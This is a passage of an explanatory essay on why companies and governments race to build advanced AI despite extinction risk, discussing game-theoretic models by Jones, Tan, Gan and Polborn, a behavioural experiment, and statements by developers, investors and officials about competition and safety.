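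Another contributor, Matthew Barnett, used Jones's model to disagree. An unsafe AI would also kill the engineers and investors behind it, and higher incomes and medical advances would benefit many people besides the company that came first. Barnett argued that each company's own interests therefore include much of what matters to society. If companies seem to be racing, it is because some expect less danger than others do, or care more about growth.

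This argument works only if the benefits are shared as widely as the danger. In Jones's model, population size does not affect the decision because everyone receives the growth and faces the risk. A gain in rank is not shared this way. If a bet changed only the ranking, an actor in the middle with α at 10 would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction to come first, while a planner who added up everyone's utility would accept none.

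Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, replied to Barnett that company leaders compete for more than widely shared benefits. Some fear that rivals they distrust will gain immense power, and a company that falls a few months behind may go bankrupt. Shulman described their reasoning as "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way". Leaders also tend to believe their competitors are at least as dangerous as they are. Each leader therefore weighs the advantage of being first against only the risk they add to what a rival would have caused anyway.

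Suppose a rival will otherwise come first with an AI that has a 20% chance of killing everyone. An actor who gains nothing from being first would build their own AI only if it were no more dangerous than the rival's. If survival is worth 10 and coming first adds 5, an actor who is sure of winning would accept a risk of up to 46.7%, compared with 33.3% if there were no rival AI. The rival's AI raises the risk the actor will accept, but the risk the actor adds still affects their decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a formal model of a race to reach the stronger conclusion that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

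Shulman also argues that these additions can accumulate, because each company's extra risk becomes the baseline for the others. In the example, a rival facing an AI with a 46.7% risk would accept a risk of up to 64.4% to regain first place. The least worried company can start the process without intending to take a large risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people who expect extinction become more impatient, which makes them less willing to invest in preventing it.

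An actor who foresaw the rival's response would have less reason to add risk, since they would probably not keep first place. Some people would also refuse because they do not want to be responsible for killing everyone, even though they would also die if a rival did it.

In a reply collected in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Barnett conceded that competition may lead companies to take more risk, because a small lead can decide whether a company makes enormous profits or goes bankrupt. But he doubted that companies were moving much faster than would be best for society, partly because regulation and trade restrictions slow them down. He considered Elon Musk's concern about rivals' power unusual, and thought most executives wanted ordinary things such as profit and market share. He argued that the prospect of great wealth and longer life would give people strong reasons to build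 AI even without rivals, unless they thought the risk was too high.

Low estimates of the risk cannot explain every leader's behaviour. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have mentioned chances of disaster between about 10% and 25%. Yet Jones's planner would accept such risks without any concern for rank, either if utility is logarithmic or in return for much longer lives. Growiec and Prettner also suggest that the few people who make these decisions may be exceptionally willing to risk extinction.

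Money alone is a weaker explanation for why people who are already rich would take such a bet. With Jones's value of life and a relative risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption would justify a 7.7% chance of death for an average American, but only a 0.7% chance for someone who already consumes ten times as much. A rich leader who knowingly accepts a risk of 10% or more probably wants something else, perhaps a longer life, power or first place.

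Barnett proposed checking whether companies lobby for rules that would slow everyone, as they should if they would rather slow down together but feel forced to compete. He knew of no such lobbying at the time. But its absence would be weak evidence that they don't want to slow down together, because they might also stay silent if they expected rivals to evade the rules.

Another test is whether leaders would wait if they had no rivals. Suppose two more years of work would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 15%. For a leader with a 1% chance of dying each year, waiting would raise the chance of living to enjoy a success from 80% to about 83%. Someone who wanted only wealth and a long life would have good reason to wait, unless they were very impatient. Shulman expects that most leaders who believe they are close to building such an AI would want a year or two for safety work if they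 had no competition, but that few would want a permanent ban. If he is right, rivalry explains their haste better than it explains their decision to build AI at all. The haste could still come from concern for rank, desire for the profits of coming first, or fear of what a rival would do with the technology.

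## Rank and risk in the race to build advanced AI

In most formal models of the race to build advanced AI, the actors don't value rank itself and compete only for a prize that depends on rank, usually profit or power. Some of these models would work the same way if the actors valued coming first for its own sake, but none includes actors who value every step up a ranking, as Robson's model does.

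*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, introduced a model of the AI race that later models followed. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) summarises it as a contest between several teams to build the first AI. Safety precautions lower a team's chance of winning but make a disaster less likely. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the other teams stop once one succeeds.

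### Why firms race when success is worth less than nothing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms compete for a rank prize, the value of reaching AGI first, but do not value rank itself. When there are few firms, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race.

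Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a disaster would cost every firm 20. If haste raises the chance of disaster to 50%, building AGI is worth −5 on average, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while a rival builds it can expect −10. Dziuda said in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

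By the same reasoning, firms have a selfish motive to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. In this model, a single firm can also help by credibly committing to caution, because its rivals then slow down too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as more firms enter, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. In Polborn's earlier model, the race can be most dangerous with two competitors. The risk in that model depends only on the least cautious competitor, so another equally cautious competitor adds no danger, and a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. Whether merging AI companies would make the race safer therefore depends partly on whether each additional project is a separate source of danger.

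### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster competing companies would develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

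In the main calculation, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the same rule, chosen to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

The companies in Gan's model do not value rank for its own sake. They compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. They hurry partly to win this prize and partly because they ignore the danger that their speed creates for their rivals.

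Removing the contest alone would lower the risk from 75% to 12%. If each company then also took full account of the danger to its rivals, the risk would fall to 6%. In that order, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points. If the companies first took full account of the danger to rivals, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then lower it by only 27 points. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm it causes responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize.

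| Assumed chance of catastrophe at racing speed | Contest's share of the gap if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These shares depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. He then chose the contest strength that would make them spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain a given speed, but it is not evidence that real companies are moving at that speed because of a contest.

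The method does not work if the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is below about 12%. Impatience and disregard for rivals would then be enough to make the companies go even faster than Gan assumes, without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates are not limited to a full-speed race, so the comparable figure should be higher.

A desire to be first for its own sake would have the same effect in Gan's equations as a larger prize, so the model can't be used to distinguish it from a desire for money. If that desire were equivalent to raising the prize from half to three-quarters of the industry's value, the companies would put all the computing power they could into capability research, and the risk would rise from 75% to 81%.

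### When the size of a disaster drops out

Tan's claim that the size of a shared disaster does not affect the decision to race comes from a model in which two states compete for a winner-take-all prize. Neither state cares about rank in this model either. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying the AI, D the cost of a disaster to each state and π the chance that the AI is safe. The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The difference, πV − I, does not include D.

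For example, let V be 100, I be 10, D be 200 and π be 50%. Deploying first is worth −60 on average, but letting the rival do so is worth −100. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes where deploying first has a negative expected value but is still better than letting the rival deploy first. A larger disaster lowers both values by the same amount, so it never makes waiting more attractive.

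The disaster drops out only because it is equally likely whichever state deploys. In the next table, the deciding state faces the same prize, cost and 50% chance of safety, but what happens if it waits varies.

| What happens if this state waits | Gain from deploying now instead of waiting | Effect of a larger disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys at once, with a 50% chance of safety | 40 | None |
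| The rival deploys a year later, with a 60% chance of safety | 40 − 0.1D | Discourages deployment, and prevents it if D is above 400 |
| Nobody deploys | 40 − 0.5D | Discourages deployment, and prevents it if D is above 80 |
| The rival deploys at once, with a 40% chance of safety | 40 + 0.1D | Encourages deployment |

Tan's assumptions lead to the second row, because in the model more time for safety research makes the AI safer. The equation for the decision leaves out this effect because it compares the two states' results at the same moment. Tan does analyse the last row, where a state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the most worried actors can have the strongest motive to race.

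Tan cites a 2025 study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon that reaches the opposite conclusion, that a sufficiently costly disaster makes mutual restraint stable. The third row explains the difference, because players in that study can still decide not to race, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and the rival will not stop.

In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Loosening them makes the technology more useful in the contest but may set off a disaster that hurts everyone. If one player has removed every restriction, the others can't lower the risk by being cautious, so they do best to remove all of theirs too, however bad the disaster would be.

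If all the players have kept some restrictions, however, any player who goes further adds to the danger. Write N for the number of players, W for the value of winning to the keenest of them, D for the cost of a disaster and α for how strongly an advantage affects who wins. Let ε be the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when a player loosens the restrictions by 1%. Restraint can last only if

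αW(N − 1)/N² ≤ ε(D + W/N)

The left side measures the reward for going further, and the right side the danger. With two players and both α and W equal to 1, ε must be at least 0.17 if D is 1, but only 0.02 if D is 10. A worse disaster therefore makes the players stop sooner.

The condition includes only the W of the player who most wants to win, because the others have to match that player or fall behind. W could stand for profit, power or the pleasure of winning. One leader who badly wanted to be first could set the level of risk for a whole industry, even if everybody else cared only about money.

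### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave in such a race. The analysis covers 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more than twice as much for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

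Choosing Unsafe also raised the player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One player's setback did not harm the other, so the experiment did not test how people behave when haste could cause a disaster for everyone.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how often they chose it.

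The results on rivalry come from exploratory analyses done afterwards. The clearest result is that players copied each other. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, after adjusting for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). Without this adjustment, the reduction is 21% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

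Even a firm result would not show that players valued rank for its own sake, because first place carried a large cash prize. Players who were behind also had a financial reason to choose Unsafe. A setback could affect only someone who won or tied, so a player certain to lose could collect the higher pay for Unsafe without risk. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. A version with no prize, a visible ranking and a setback that affected both players would come much closer to testing whether people risk a shared disaster for rank.

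### What developers say about competition

When Barnett suggested in 2025 that companies trapped in a race should be lobbying for rules to slow everyone down, he knew of no such lobbying. By 2026 there were prominent public calls for such rules. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the American government to support an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House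 officials.

These statements suggest that some people at the leading companies feel pushed to go faster than they would like, but they do not show what the pressure consists of. Gan cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the objection that a company may lose its commercial lead, a rank prize, if it slows down. But someone who simply wanted to stay ahead would also refuse to slow down alone, and might welcome a common limit because it would keep the companies in the same order.

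The companies' lobbying is less consistent than their public statements. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. A company could oppose those audits and still sincerely want an international limit on speed, but its support for a limit would be more convincing if it had lobbied for one that required it to give something up.

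On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

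In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race. Even if it led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%. Signing the accord did not require any company to give up its place in the race, so it is also weak evidence of what any of them would sacrifice for safety.

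Some developers race because they think a rival would be more dangerous. Tan interprets statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, this way. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Musk presented xAI as a corrective to the failings of OpenAI and Google. For people who believe this, a high rank is a way to make the outcome safer. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to be first for other reasons, so one cannot tell from their statements alone which motive came first.

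Disagreement about the danger explains only some of the differences between developers. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. But Hubinger stayed, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. They may have chosen differently because they disagreed about whether working at Anthropic would reduce the danger.

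There is little direct evidence that developers want rank for its own sake. Companies do publicise prestigious achievements. Axios reports, for instance, that OpenAI announced a proof of one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems by a model it had not yet released. But the announcement may also have helped to attract customers and staff, and a company that wants credit for a proof would not necessarily risk a disaster to get it.

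Sharing the prize would better test whether companies race for profit. In Tan's model, nobody gains from deploying first if the winner must give half of the proceeds to the loser. If companies agreed to such a rule and still cut safety work to finish first, a desire for rank or power would be a more plausible explanation than profit.

### Investors and who bears the loss

A company's investors can favour a dangerous plan even if they don't care about rank, because other people would bear most of the damage. Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion has a 90% chance of gaining $50 billion and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that people survive but that costs $1 trillion in all. The shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so on average they gain $35 billion, while society as a whole loses $55 billion.

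Tan calculates that correcting this in a two-player race would require the company or state deploying the AI to put up collateral of twice what a disaster would cost each player. The deployer would lose the collateral if it went ahead without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Few companies could afford this for a large disaster. Extinction would be different because, as Barnett argued, it would kill the investors too.

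Investors also differ in how much they care which company wins. Someone with equal stakes in all three of Gan's companies would receive the same share of the prize whichever one won, so they would prefer the common rule that takes 69 months. A founder or early backer with most of their wealth in one company would want that company to win. The model therefore predicts that investors with broad portfolios will be more willing to support a slowdown, even if nobody cares about rank.

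Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that about a third of American wealth is in those shares. DeMarzo and colleagues' theory of herding would predict that people buy such shares because they fear being left behind. But many people own them through funds that track the whole market, so the amount they hold is weak evidence of their motives.

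### What governments say about the race

American officials often describe AI as a contest for first place. In May 2026, President Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies because he disliked an earlier version of the text. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the country's lead, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Newsday). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes him promising to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

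Such remarks are the closest these governments come to stating a desire for status. "Everybody" includes allies, whose progress in AI is much less of a military threat than China's. But leading the world in AI could also bring wealth and military power, and politicians often boast to voters about their country's position.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a reason that has more to do with security. He said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". If China would go on regardless and its AI would be just as dangerous, an American pause would do nothing to prevent a disaster. This is the case in which the size of the disaster does not affect Tan's calculation.

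Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence before the United States. They find no clear sign of it in China's public statements or behaviour. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story that China is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China could still be working in secret, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may start to race if it believes the United States is doing so.

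Commercial interests also complicate the evidence about American motives. Much of the lobbying that portrays China as a rival in a race comes from technology companies, which benefit from looser regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow rival countries. The American government has also repeatedly loosened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to stay ahead above all else.

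Officials may also want to race because they consider the danger small. In September 2026, Trump played down calls for a slowdown. A government that expects almost no risk of extinction could reject a pause even if it did not care about status.

Ideology could make a government accept a much higher risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind an adversary, and compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who valued life under a rival's rule at 2 and life after a victory at 11 would accept up to an 82% chance of extinction to avoid certain defeat, even if they didn't care about rank.

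The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view in 1942, when colleagues on the American atomic bomb project feared that an explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. He later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton eventually decided to stop the project only if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy", because the physicists could not be sure that they were using the right model. He suggests that a more realistic estimate at the time might have been 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.
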